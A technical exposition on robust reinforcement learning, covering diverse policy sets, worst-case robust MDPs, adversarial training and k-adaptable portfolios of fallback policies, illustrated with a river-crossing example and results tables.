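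DOMiNO can also keep policies near a chosen distance $\ell_0$ by multiplying the diversity reward by $1-(\ell/\ell_0)^3$, where $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest other policy. At half the target distance the factor is 0.875, so the policies move apart. At the target it is 0, and at one and a half times the target it is −2.375, which pulls them back together. The similarity penalty at the junction, however, always gives a small reward for moving further away.

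Zahavy and colleagues found that a SMERL-style gate could match DOMiNO after careful tuning when both methods used the same distance measure. But the weight that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

### When does variety guarantee robustness?

If two policies share no states, a change to any one state is guaranteed to affect at most one of them. This no longer holds if the change covers more than one state or if the policies share states, as the two crossings at the junction do.

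Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers the wider set of changes described earlier, such as a blocked forest path. Its proof assumes finitely many states and actions and deterministic transitions, and the set of policies must be large enough to include every near-optimal deterministic policy. If a task has 20 states where either of two actions is equally good, there are at least $2^{20}$ such policies, or about a million. Their robot experiments used five policies and continuous states, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing policies for a smaller set would require a measure of distance between trajectories.

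One step in deriving the algorithm from the theorem also contains an error. Kumar and colleagues state that a trajectory gives at least as much information about the policy as the sum of the information from its states. Suppose two policies drive in separate lanes for ten steps. Every state identifies the policy, so the sum is $10\log 2$, but the trajectory can't provide more than $\log 2$. The correct lower bound is the average over the states. For episodes of fixed length, this only changes the scale of the reward, and the algorithm still makes sense.

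### What the perturbation tests found

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots with three kinds of change: an obstacle, a push on a joint, and motors that fail for up to 100 steps. After each change, every policy ran for one episode, and the best one ran five more times for the final score. Averaged over three training runs, SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary training with either one or five policies. Ordinary training did better with five policies than with one in eight of the nine combinations of robot and change, so some of the benefit comes from having several attempts rather than from deliberate variety.

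The scores of individual policies show how much the alternatives added. These are from one training run on a walking robot, where policy 1 did best without any change (higher is better):

| Change | Policy 1 | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 894 | 894 |
| Obstacle, height 0.2 | 689 | 765 |
| Obstacle, height 0.4 | 500 | 614 |
| Push, strength 50 | 788 | 788 |
| Push, strength 70 | 475 | 514 |
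| Push, strength 90 | 35 | 122 |

The gains are moderate, and some may be noise. Policy 1 scored 77 points more with an obstacle of height 0.3 than with one of height 0.2, a difference about as large as the gain from switching policies at height 0.2. Kumar and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ using one of the obstacle tests, so the method was slightly tuned to the kind of change used to evaluate it.

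Zahavy and colleagues ran a larger test in 2022, with ten policies, two tasks (walking and standing), five kinds of change and 20 training runs. Each policy had ten trial episodes in the changed environment, and the best one then ran 40 more. The chosen policy did about as well as a single ordinary policy under small changes, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward under large ones. A control set of ten policies trained only for the task helps to separate the effect of variety from the effect of choosing the best of ten. Choosing the policy still took 100 trial episodes.

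Fu and colleagues later had less success with both methods. On their humanoid robot, SMERL and their reimplementation of DOMiNO each had a diversity score of about 0.01, compared with 0.71 for the better version of their method. The score measures differences in joint forces, which neither method maximises. But the result shows that policies can be different enough by one measure and almost identical by another.

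### Searching a stored repertoire

A designer can also keep thousands of behaviours and search them after something breaks. For the six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully and colleagues described each gait by the proportion of time each leg touches the ground. With five levels per leg, this gives a grid of $5^6=15{,}625$ cells. They searched in simulation for the fastest gait in each cell and filled about 13,000 cells. The grid acts as a distance threshold, since only the faster of two gaits in the same cell is kept.

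The robot also uses distance during recovery. It tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the result, and adjusts its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on the broken leg fails, the robot lowers its predicted speeds for others that use the leg in the same way. It stops searching when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best remaining prediction.

Cully and colleagues tested four kinds of leg damage and ran the whole procedure 40 times for each. The damage slowed a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 m/s to about 0.04 m/s. The recovered gaits had median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 m/s, after a median of eight attempts and 66 seconds. A similar search over the gait's 36 original parameters found no working gait, which suggests that the repertoire was essential. The exact features mattered less, since even six chosen at random from a list of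 63 gave broadly similar results.

### More variety does not always mean more robustness

The choice of features mattered much more in Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's friction and mass tests, which compared their method, AutoQD, with five others. The "effective number" in the table is a diversity score that counts near copies as one policy. The last two columns show the best policy's total performance over a range of changes.

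| Method | What it compares | Effective number of policies | Friction | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | State-action visits | 12.2 | 1,430 | 296 |
| Aurora | Last state of an episode | 2.9 | 1,309 | 261 |
| LSTM-Aurora | Whole trajectory | 3.4 | 1,226 | 272 |
| DvD-ES | Actions in sampled states | 1.1 | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | States, with a classifier | 5.5 | 496 | 71 |
| RegularQD | Hand-chosen features | 1.6 | 30 | 13 |

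The most varied set was also the most robust, but among the other methods, more variety did not always bring more robustness. SMERL had the second most varied set and did poorly on both tests. The DvD-ES policies were nearly identical, yet the best of them handled changes in friction nearly as well as AutoQD's best policy. A single good gait can therefore be enough to cope with a change in friction. The comparison also favours methods with large sets, which are more likely to contain a policy that happens to suit the new conditions. In addition, the diversity score is based on state-action visits, the same quantity that AutoQD varies.

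Selecting for variety can also fill a set with useless policies. Kumar and colleagues tested DIAYN, a method that rewards distinguishable behaviour and ignores the task, and found that its policies only occasionally solved the task. On a simulated running robot, AutoQD found many distinct but slow ways to slide forward with tiny joint movements. A quality floor would remove most of these policies, but those that remain may still be unnecessary. In Kumar and colleagues' obstacle tests on a running robot, the policy that did best without an obstacle also did best at all five obstacle heights, so the other four policies weren't needed.

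## Why is one policy trained for the worst case not a fallback?

A robust policy is the single policy with the highest worst-case value over the uncertainty set. It is not a fallback because it replaces the main policy from the start, instead of taking over only when something goes wrong.

### The worst-case rule at the river

The river crossing shows what the worst-case rule costs. Leave out lane closures, so that the flood severity $f$ is the only unknown. The left lane of the bridge is then worth $10(1-f)$ and the hill road is always worth 7. (The right lane and the riverside road never do better than the left lane.)

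| Floods considered | Left lane guarantees | Hill road guarantees | Robust choice | Loss on a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ up to 0.2 | 8 | 7 | Left lane | 0 |
| $f$ up to 0.3 | 7 | 7 | Either | 0 or 3 |
| $f$ up to 0.5 | 5 | 7 | Hill road | 3 |
| $f$ up to 1 | 0 | 7 | Hill road | 3 |

The robust policy trained for floods up to 0.2 is the same as the main policy, so storing it as a fallback would add nothing. The one trained for floods up to 1 takes the hill road every day and gives up 3 whenever the river is low. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because a van that takes the left lane with probability $q$ is guaranteed only $7(1-q)$.

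Worst-case training picks the same route whether a flood of severity 1 comes every spring or once in a thousand years. But a van that keeps both policies, and knows the state of the river before it sets out, gets 10 on dry days and 7 in the worst flood. The hill road is a good fallback for that van, and it lowers the reward only if the van also takes it on dry days.

### Robust Markov decision processes

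Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out the general theory at about the same time. Both were concerned with errors in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. Even small errors can cause the policy that is optimal for the estimates to do badly under the true probabilities.

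A robust Markov decision process has a set $\mathcal U$ of possible transition functions where an ordinary MDP has a single $P$. The designer looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}\ V_P^{\pi}(s_0)$$

One can picture the minimum as the move of an adversary who reads the agent's policy and then picks the transition probabilities.

#### Deriving the worst-case Bellman equation

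Let $V_n(s)$ be the largest reward the agent can guarantee from state $s$ with $n$ steps left, and let $\mathcal U(s,a)$ be the set of distributions the adversary may use when the agent takes action $a$ in $s$. After the agent picks $a$, the adversary must choose a distribution $p$ for the current step and a distribution for every later step.

Assume that the choice of $p$ leaves every later choice open. The adversary can then plan backwards. From each possible next state $s'$, the worst that the adversary can do to a well-prepared agent is to hold it to $V_{n-1}(s')$. That leaves only $p$ to choose, and the adversary puts as much probability as possible on the next states with low values:

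$$V_n(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big]$$

For a task without a fixed end, the same function $V$ appears on both sides of the equation. Iyengar proves that each update multiplies the distance between any two guesses for $V$ by at most $\gamma$. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 updates reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size.

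Taking the minimum can change which action an agent picks. Suppose action A leads to a state worth 10 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 2. Action B always leads to a state worth 8. There is no immediate reward, and $\gamma=0.9$. At the middle estimate of 0.8, A is worth $0.9\,(8+0.4)=7.56$ and B is worth 7.2, so an ordinary agent picks A. The adversary would set the probability to 0.7, which makes A worth 6.84, so the robust agent picks B.

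How much extra computation does this take? Nilim and El Ghaoui describe it as "practically no extra computing cost". They build $\mathcal U(s,a)$ from statistical confidence regions, for which the minimum reduces to a search over one number, and the total work grows only by a logarithmic factor. Iyengar's timings are less flattering. With 500 states, robust value iteration took about 8.8 seconds against 4.7 for the ordinary version, and with 2,000 states it took 650 seconds against 136. (Iyengar calls these results preliminary and the code unoptimised.)

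#### The robust policy is optimal in one environment

Once the equation is solved, the distributions that the adversary picked for each state and action define an ordinary MDP, $P^*$, and the robust policy is optimal for it. The robust policy is therefore the best policy for an imagined environment, much like the fallback that Lecerf proposed. But the adversary picks $P^*$ only for its severity, whereas Lecerf wanted the most expected change that calls for different behaviour. The worst-case rule does not require the robust policy to differ from the main policy, as the first row of the river table shows.

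### Rectangularity

The derivation depended on the adversary's choice for one state and action not restricting its choices for the others. Iyengar, following earlier work in economics, calls this property rectangularity. It means that $\mathcal U$ is the product of the separate sets $\mathcal U(s,a)$. If only two probabilities are uncertain, the permitted pairs fill a rectangle.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied a weaker independence assumption, in which the adversary's choices are independent between states but may be linked between actions in the same state. For example, a van must choose between two roads, each worth 10 when open and 0 when blocked, and the adversary can block only one. Always taking the same road guarantees only 0, but choosing by coin toss guarantees 5 on average, because the adversary knows the van's policy but not how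 the coin will land. Under full independence, the adversary could block both roads, and the coin toss would also guarantee only 0.

Without a rectangularity assumption, the problem is NP-hard even when $\mathcal U$ is convex. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that the two rectangular kinds are the only tractable ones unless the rewards are also restricted. Algorithms for the weaker kind, s-rectangular sets, are still improving. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives a single framework for solving a broad class of these problems.

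#### Bad luck that cannot happen

Iyengar illustrates the drawback with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals only whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the ball is red. It wins with probability 1/3, whatever the mix of the other 60.

A rectangular model treats the two announcements as independent uncertainties. For the first, the adversary assumes that all 60 unknown balls are green, so the ball has only a 1/3 chance of not being green. For the second, it assumes that all 60 are blue, so a ball that isn't green has only a 1/3 chance of being red. No urn can fit both assumptions, but the model combines them and gives the bet a 1/9 chance of winning. A robust agent would therefore trade the bet for a sure payment of 0.2.

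Rain and other physical causes that act in many places at once create the same problem, because a rectangular adversary can make each stretch of road slippery in whatever way does the most harm there. Tirinzoni, Petrik and colleagues (2018) report in *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the resulting policies are often too conservative in practice. Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2023) also report in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that the uncertainty sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular.

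For the van, independence doesn't weaken the guarantee, because each policy uses one route and each route is at its worst in the largest flood. Rectangularity matters when a single trip passes through several uncertain places.

#### Does the environment change during the task?

Under rectangularity, the adversary may also pick a new distribution every time the agent returns to the same state. Iyengar considers this reasonable for road traffic, where conditions can shift before a driver comes back to the same junction, but less reasonable for data networks, where a packet may return to a node within moments. Many real environments are unknown but fixed. However, Iyengar proves that a policy that depends only on the present state has the same worst-case value whether the environment is fixed or changing.

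Iyengar adds that such policies are not optimal against a fixed unknown environment, where the agent should use what it has seen. This can't be right as a statement about the guarantee, because the environment $P^*$ from the previous section is fixed, and no policy can exceed the robust value there, whether or not it learns. Learning helps in the milder environments, which don't affect the worst-case value.

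Lutz and colleagues note that robust methods generally assume the agent must act before the uncertainty is resolved. If the van can check a flood gauge, it has no reason to commit to one route for the whole year, which favors having several policies over one.

### The adversary as a second learner

The exact methods go through a table of states. A robot with continuous joint positions has no such table, so researchers replaced the inner minimum with a second neural network that learns to make the first one fail. If $\nu$ is the adversary's policy, the two networks play

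$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

This is a zero-sum game, since whatever the agent gains the adversary loses.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained the two players in turn:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent for a number of rounds.
2. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary to lower the agent's reward.
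3. Go back to the first step.

The agents were simulated robots that had to balance, swim, hop or run, and the adversary pushed on chosen parts of the body, such as a foot. Without an adversary, the robots trained against one did about as well as ordinarily trained robots, or better. They also coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground, neither of which the adversary had controlled.

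The limit on the adversary's force acts as the uncertainty set. The adversary sees the state and can push differently in each one, so the set is effectively rectangular, and the robot trains against gusts that always arrive at the worst moment.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions instead. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. In the other, the environment executes a blend of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $b$, $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$. If a car at the junction chooses 2 m/s², the adversary chooses −4 m/s² and $\alpha=0.1$, the car accelerates at 1.4 m/s². A single number sets the strength of the disturbance, which is easier to choose than a set of forces for every part of a body. These agents,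 too, often did better than ordinary ones even without disturbances. Tessler and colleagues interpret this as a form of regularisation, which keeps a learner from fitting its training conditions too closely.

#### Why one adversary may be too few

An alternating loop can cycle without settling. In the two-road example, the adversary blocks the left road, the van learns to take the right one, the adversary moves the block, and the van switches back. Each side gains by switching, so the van may never learn to choose by coin toss, which guarantees 5.

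Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found a related weakness in agents controlling simulated robots. An agent trained against one adversary was not consistently robust, and a newly trained adversary could exploit it badly. They therefore trained the agent against several adversaries with different random initialisations, drawing one at random for each episode. The agent could no longer specialise against a single opponent, and it became more robust to changes in the robots' dynamics. It performed comparably to agents trained with domain randomisation, in which the designer varies the simulator's parameters at random during training.

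All three methods produce a single policy. If the van's training ends just after the adversary has blocked the left road, the designer gets only a policy that takes the right road, even though training had produced a good policy for each blockage.

### Robust reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Before 2025, researchers had mostly tested their methods on separate tasks and against one kind of disturbance at a time. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which the user can disturb the agent's observations, the rewards it sees, its actions or the environment itself. The disturbance can come from random noise, an adversary, a change in the robot's body or a change in its surroundings, and it can occur at every step, once per episode or at intervals.

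Gu and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with PPO, a standard algorithm, and added random noise to its observations or actions. Its performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the noise appeared only after training. Methods designed for robustness also lost performance. One of them, OMPO, did much worse on a four-legged robot when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant.

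In another test, the robot had to open a door whose distance and handle height changed together. ATLA, which alternates between training an agent and an adversary much as Pinto and colleagues did, was less robust than RSC, a method that generates extra training data. This is only one comparison, but it involves the kind of linked change that a rectangular adversary represents poorly.

Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as the adversary. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the agent to act on. These false states hurt a four-legged robot's performance more than uniform noise in the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500.

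#### Breaking ties among robust policies

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) addresses a gap in the worst-case rule, which can't choose between policies that have the same worst-case value but differ everywhere else. In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach a rewarding state. One action succeeds with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. At $\xi=0$ neither ever succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and counts as robust, even though the second action is better at every other $\xi$. At $\xi=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, always taking the second action is worth about 2.47, compared with 1.41 for always taking the first.

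A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the set and better in at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that is both robust and best-effort. Their algorithm finds the robust policies, then keeps those with the highest value in the most favourable environment. If several remain, it compares how fast their values change as conditions move away from the two extremes.

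They tested it on a slippery grid where the agent had two ways to move in each direction. One slipped with a fixed probability, and the other slipped at most that often. PRISM, a popular program for analysing MDPs, picked the better move in 21–23% of the states when the input listed it second and in 85–90% when the input listed it first. With the extra step, the better move was picked in every state. On a grid of 10,000 states, the extra step increased the running time from about 49 seconds to 54.

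In the river example, the rule breaks the tie when floods can reach exactly 0.3. Both routes guarantee 7, but the left lane is better in every smaller flood, so a best-effort van takes it. If floods can reach 0.31, the left lane guarantees 6.9 and the hill road 7, so there is no tie and the van takes the hill road every day. Abate and colleagues name policies that are close to the best guarantee as a next step. That would help here, but it would still produce one policy for all conditions, and if floods could reach 1, the tolerance would have to be at least 7 to put the van on the bridge.

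### How an adversary can supply fallbacks

The training loop produces fallbacks if the designer stores each policy instead of overwriting it. Let $\Pi$ be the portfolio, which at first contains only the main policy.

1. Find the environment in which the best policy in the portfolio does worst: $\mu'\in\arg\min_{\mu\in\mathcal U}\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_\mu^\pi$.
2. Train a best response, that is, an optimal policy $\pi^*_{\mu'}$ for this environment.
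3. Add it to $\Pi$ and repeat until the new policy brings no worthwhile gain in $\mu'$.

The adversary should choose $\mu'$ once per episode and keep it fixed. If it could adjust the wind at every step, the best response would be a policy for wind that reacts to the drone, and as Abate and colleagues remark, real wind does not depend on what the drone does.

If flood severity can go up to 1, the adversary first chooses $f=1$, where the left lane is worth nothing. The best response is the hill road, worth 7. In the second round, the adversary can't push the portfolio's value below 7, and the best response is again the hill road, so the loop stops. The van now has the best available route for every flood severity, and the designer needed neither a distance threshold nor probabilities. No tie occurred at the switching point, because the adversary first chose the severe flood instead of one just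 above 0.3.

Like the worst-case rule, though, the loop doesn't account for how probable each environment is. If the designer has room for only one fallback, the adversary will choose the most destructive environment in $\mathcal U$ for it, however improbable.

#### Environments where every policy fails

A more serious problem arises when the set contains an environment that no policy can handle. Suppose floods reach at most 0.8, which leaves the left lane worth 2, but a rare storm can close all four routes and make each worth 0. The adversary picks the storm, and every policy is a best response to it, so training may well return the left lane again. The portfolio hasn't improved, so the storm is still its worst environment and the adversary picks it again in the next round. The loop stalls and never tries a flood, where the hill road would have raised the van's value from 2 to 7.

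The stall can be harder to recognise with neural networks. If every action leads to the same bad result, the learner can't tell from the rewards how to improve, and it may drift to arbitrary behaviour that the designer then stores as a fallback. At the junction, if an adversary could enlarge every car's collision radius without limit, any crossing would end in a collision. The best response might be to stop short and never cross, which is safe but doesn't do the task.

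This happens because a low value can mean either a bad policy or a hopeless environment, an ambiguity that Engelen and colleagues describe. One remedy is to limit the adversary's strength, as Pinto and colleagues did with forces and Tessler and colleagues did with $\alpha$. But a limit low enough to exclude every hopeless environment may also exclude severe ones that a fallback could handle. The designer could instead discard any environment whose best response misses the lowest acceptable score, but would waste a training run on each one. Or the adversary could maximise regret, as some methods for generating training environments do. The storm has a regret of 0 because no route does better than the left lane, while the flood of 0.8 has a regret of 5.

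### The case for a single robust policy

A robust policy needs no flood gauge and no switching, so the designer tests one policy instead of two policies and the mechanism that chooses between them.

A robust policy can also give up little under normal conditions. In Iyengar's experiments, an agent decided at each step whether to stop and collect a reward. With uncertainty sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, report a much better worst-case travel time in a path-planning example, even when the designer had only roughly guessed the level of uncertainty.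 Both studies deal with errors in estimated probabilities, and these errors are usually modest. The van loses more because a severe flood calls for a completely different route.

Whether a fallback is worth the trouble depends on how reliably the agent detects the change and on what a mistake costs. Suppose that the bridge floods completely on one day in five and that driving onto it then costs 100. If the van misses a fraction $m$ of the floods and never raises a false alarm, its average value with both policies is

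$$0.8\cdot10+0.2\,\big[7(1-m)-100m\big]=9.4-21.4\,m$$

Always taking the hill road gives 7. The van with a fallback averages more than that only if it misses fewer than about 11% of floods. If a flooded bridge merely made the trip worthless, as in the original example, the fallback would do better however poor the gauge was, because even a van that missed every flood would average 8.

A designer can also apply robust training to the fallback alone, using only the environments where the main policy fails. At the junction, the designer could train the fallback for the worst case among collision radii 40% to 70% larger than normal. This would give it a margin that training for exactly 50% might not, and the main policy could still make the fast crossing on ordinary days.

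## How many fallbacks are needed?

Every extra policy needs training, testing and sometimes formal approval, so a designer has good reason to keep the portfolio small. A policy is worth adding only if it lowers the regret that remains with the existing ones.

Let $k$ be the number of policies in the portfolio, including the main policy if the designer keeps it. The designer wants at least one of them to have small regret in every possible environment:

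$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal U}\ \min_{i=1,\dots,k}\ \mathrm{reg}(\mu,\pi_i)$$

The designer first prepares $k$ policies, the environment then turns out to be the worst one for that set, and the agent uses whichever of them works best there. Lutz and colleagues call this problem k-adaptable policy synthesis.

The idea comes from operations research, where Bertsimas and Caramanis introduced it in 2010 as "finite adaptability". A planner makes some decisions immediately, prepares $k$ plans for the rest, and picks one of them once the uncertain numbers are known. The planner minimises the worst-case cost, not the regret. Bertsimas and Caramanis also gave a continuity condition under which the cost should approach that of a planner who can respond freely as $k$ grows. *Finite adaptability in two-stage robust optimization* (Kedad-Sidhoum, Medvedev and Meunier, 2023) gives counterexamples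 and proves convergence under a stricter condition. In one counterexample, responding freely costs 0 but any finite number of plans costs 2, because one of the immediate decisions has to fit every plan. The two conditions are the same when there are no immediate decisions, as in a portfolio of complete policies.

### The river crossing with one, two and three policies

Suppose the flood severity $f$ and the lane closure $g$ can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the van's driver knows both before setting out. The table gives the regret of several portfolios in three environments, which include the largest regret each portfolio can have for any values of $f$ and $g$.

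| Policies kept | Normal day | Left lane closed ($g=1$) | Full flood ($f=1$) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane | 0 | 9.8 | 7 | 9.8 |
| Right lane | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Hill road | 3 | 2.8 | 0 | 3 |
| Left lane, hill road | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Right lane, hill road | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both lanes, hill road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best single deterministic policy is to take the hill road, with a regret of 3. A van that randomly picks the hill road 69% of the time and the right lane otherwise has a worst-case regret of about 2.14. If the designer starts from the main policy, which takes the left lane, the best fallback is the hill road, but this pair has a regret of 2.8, hardly better than the hill road alone. The best pair is the right lane and the hill road, which has a regret of 0.2 and leaves out the main policy.

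The designer may still do better to keep the main policy. The right lane loses 0.2 on every normal day, whereas the pair with the left lane loses 2.8 only when that lane is closed. Both pairs take the hill road in a full flood. If every dry day is either normal or has a full closure, keeping the main policy is better on average when closures affect fewer than one dry day in fifteen.

Regret falls to zero with three policies. The designer would miss this portfolio if the distance threshold treated the two lanes as the same strategy.

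### An exact search

Lutz and colleagues start from a finite list of possible environments. Any portfolio divides the list into groups that share a policy, so the designer can search over the groupings and find the best shared policy for each group. Their program, KAPS, does this with two nested branch-and-bound searches. Branch and bound is a technique that builds solutions step by step and discards a partial solution as soon as it provably can't lead to anything better than the best complete solution so far. KAPS works as follows:

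1. Find a reasonable grouping quickly by moving environments between groups while this helps, and record its regret.
2. Build other groupings by adding one environment at a time, starting with those that are hardest to combine with another environment.
3. Compute a lower bound on the regret of each partial grouping, and discard the grouping if the bound is no better than the best regret so far. Adding an environment to a group can never reduce the group's regret, so a bound for any two members also holds for the whole group.
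4. For each complete grouping, search for the best policy for each group by requiring or forbidding one action at a time. Here the lower bound comes from solving each environment separately under the same restrictions, since a shared policy can't do better than a separate policy for each environment.

With two policies and the three environments in the river table, the program might first group the normal day with the lane closure and leave the flood on its own. Using the right lane for the first group and the hill road for the flood gives a regret of 0.2. Any single deterministic policy for both the normal day and the flood has a regret of at least 3, so the program can discard every grouping that puts those two together.

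Without such shortcuts, the search would be infeasible even for small problems. One benchmark, about a rescue team in a disaster area, has 12 possible layouts, 32 states and eight actions. There are 2,047 ways to divide the layouts into two groups, and about $8\times10^{28}$ deterministic policies.

KAPS considers only memoryless policies, which choose each action from the current state alone. A policy with memory could identify its environment and then change its behaviour, so it could contain several policies while counting as one.

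#### The benefit of a second policy

Lutz and colleagues tested KAPS on six problems: disaster rescue, power management, machine maintenance, and three standard test tasks called Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking and Taxi. In all six, adding a second policy reduced regret the most. In Frozen Lake, tested on a 4×4 grid with seven possible arrangements of holes, the best single policy had a regret of 1.00, and two policies reduced it to zero. In power management, with six environments, the best single policy had a regret of 5.92, and two policies again reduced it to zero. In the other four problems, the second policy reduced regret substantially, and further policies brought smaller gains.

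This pattern is common but not guaranteed. Suppose a robot has to leave a building through one of three doors, only one of which is unlocked, and it has time to try only one. With one or two policies it can fail completely, because the unlocked door may be one that no policy tries, so only the third policy helps. The benchmark lists were also short, with 5 to 18 environments in the instances used for this comparison, and regret must reach zero once there is a policy for each environment.

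The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is for KAPS. With two policies, KAPS solved maintenance problems with up to 501 states, or up to 100 environments, in about 100 seconds or less. But on an 8×8 Frozen Lake with only 64 states and five environments, it couldn't prove within five minutes that its best single policy was optimal. At that point, the proven lower bound on regret was 20% below the best regret it had found.

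### Is there a number that is always enough?

A limited number of fallbacks is sometimes enough to achieve the best worst-case value. *Bounding the Optimal Number of Policies for Robust K-Adaptability* (Kurtz, 2024) considers problems with finitely many possible solutions and $n$ uncertain numbers that range over a convex set. If the loss of each solution is a continuous, concave function of those numbers, $n+1$ prepared solutions give the same worst-case loss as a free choice among all solutions. This covers an MDP whose rewards depend linearly on $n$ uncertain numbers, because the value of each policy is then linear too.

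When $n=1$, each policy's value plotted against the uncertain number is a straight line. An agent that can choose any policy always gets the value of the highest line. The lowest point on the upper edge of these lines is the best possible worst-case value, and at most two lines are needed to keep the edge from dropping below it, one on each side. Those two policies therefore guarantee the same minimum as the full set.

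However, they may be far below the upper edge elsewhere, so the result doesn't limit regret. At the river, the hill road alone has the best worst-case value if floods are the only uncertainty, but it has a regret of 3 on a normal day. The result also doesn't generally apply to changes in transition probabilities, which can affect a policy's value in more complicated ways.

In an example by Engelen and colleagues, regret keeps falling as the portfolio grows. An actuator has an unknown slip level $p$ between 0 and 1. The agent chooses a calibration $c$ from the nine settings $0, 1/8, \dots, 1$ and succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single choice is $c=1/2$, which has a worst-case regret of 1/4 when $p$ is 0 or 1. The worst-case regret falls to 1/16 with the portfolio $\{0,1/2,1\}$ and to 1/64 with $\{0,1/4,1/2,3/4,1\}$.

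Smaller portfolios can do equally well here. The settings 1/4 and 3/4 are enough for a regret of 1/16, because every slip level is within 1/4 of one of them. The four settings 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 give a regret of 1/64. Going from one policy to two, or from two to four, divides the regret by four. Zero regret requires all nine settings, because each is the only best choice for some slip level.

### Building a portfolio from a grid

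When the parameters are continuous, a designer can't list every environment. Engelen and colleagues use an approximate method:

1. Divide the range of each parameter into ten intervals. With two parameters, this gives a grid of 100 cells.
2. Compute an optimal policy for the midpoint of each cell.
3. Estimate the regret of each of these policies in every cell, using its worst value within the cell. This gives each policy a regret profile, a list of 100 numbers.
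4. Group similar profiles with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and keep the policy closest to the centre of each group.

The method compares policies by their regret in each cell, so two policies that act differently but have the same regret in every cell fall into the same group. Unlike Lecerf's proposal, it requires no behavioural distance or distance threshold.

Engelen and colleagues tested the method on cooling a data centre, where the effectiveness of the cooling and the ambient pressure are uncertain, and on flying a drone through a three-dimensional grid with uncertain wind and unreliable actuators. The table shows the largest regret among 1,000 randomly chosen parameter settings, averaged over three repetitions:

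| Task | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | 5 policies | 7 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 98 states | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Drone, 358 states | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Drone, 1,813 states | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Data centre, 330 states | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 1.79 | 0.80 |

Again, the second policy makes the most difference. In the data centre, it reduces regret by 73%, and a total of ten policies reduces it by 94%. But a single policy's regret is already small compared with the values in these environments, which can reach 2,080 in the data centre and 100 in the drone tasks. These environments apparently don't require plans as different as the bridge and the hill road.

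A single policy may also be able to do better than these figures show, because k-means selects for a typical profile rather than the smallest worst-case regret. In the smallest drone task, one of the 100 candidates had an estimated worst-case regret of 0.039, compared with 0.053 for the policy the clustering selected. The true worst-case regrets could be larger than all these figures, because the 1,000 samples may not include the worst parameters.

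The number of cells grows quickly with the number of parameters. Five parameters with ten intervals each would give 100,000 cells. With only 100 cells, building the portfolios took 39 minutes for the largest drone task and 46 minutes for the data centre. Identifying the best member during operation also takes longer with a larger portfolio.

### Why exact solutions are hard to compute

Computing an optimal policy for one known discounted MDP takes polynomial time. Lutz and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard even when $k=1$, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Finding a single policy for several environments is therefore hard even when there is no need to decide which environments should share a policy.

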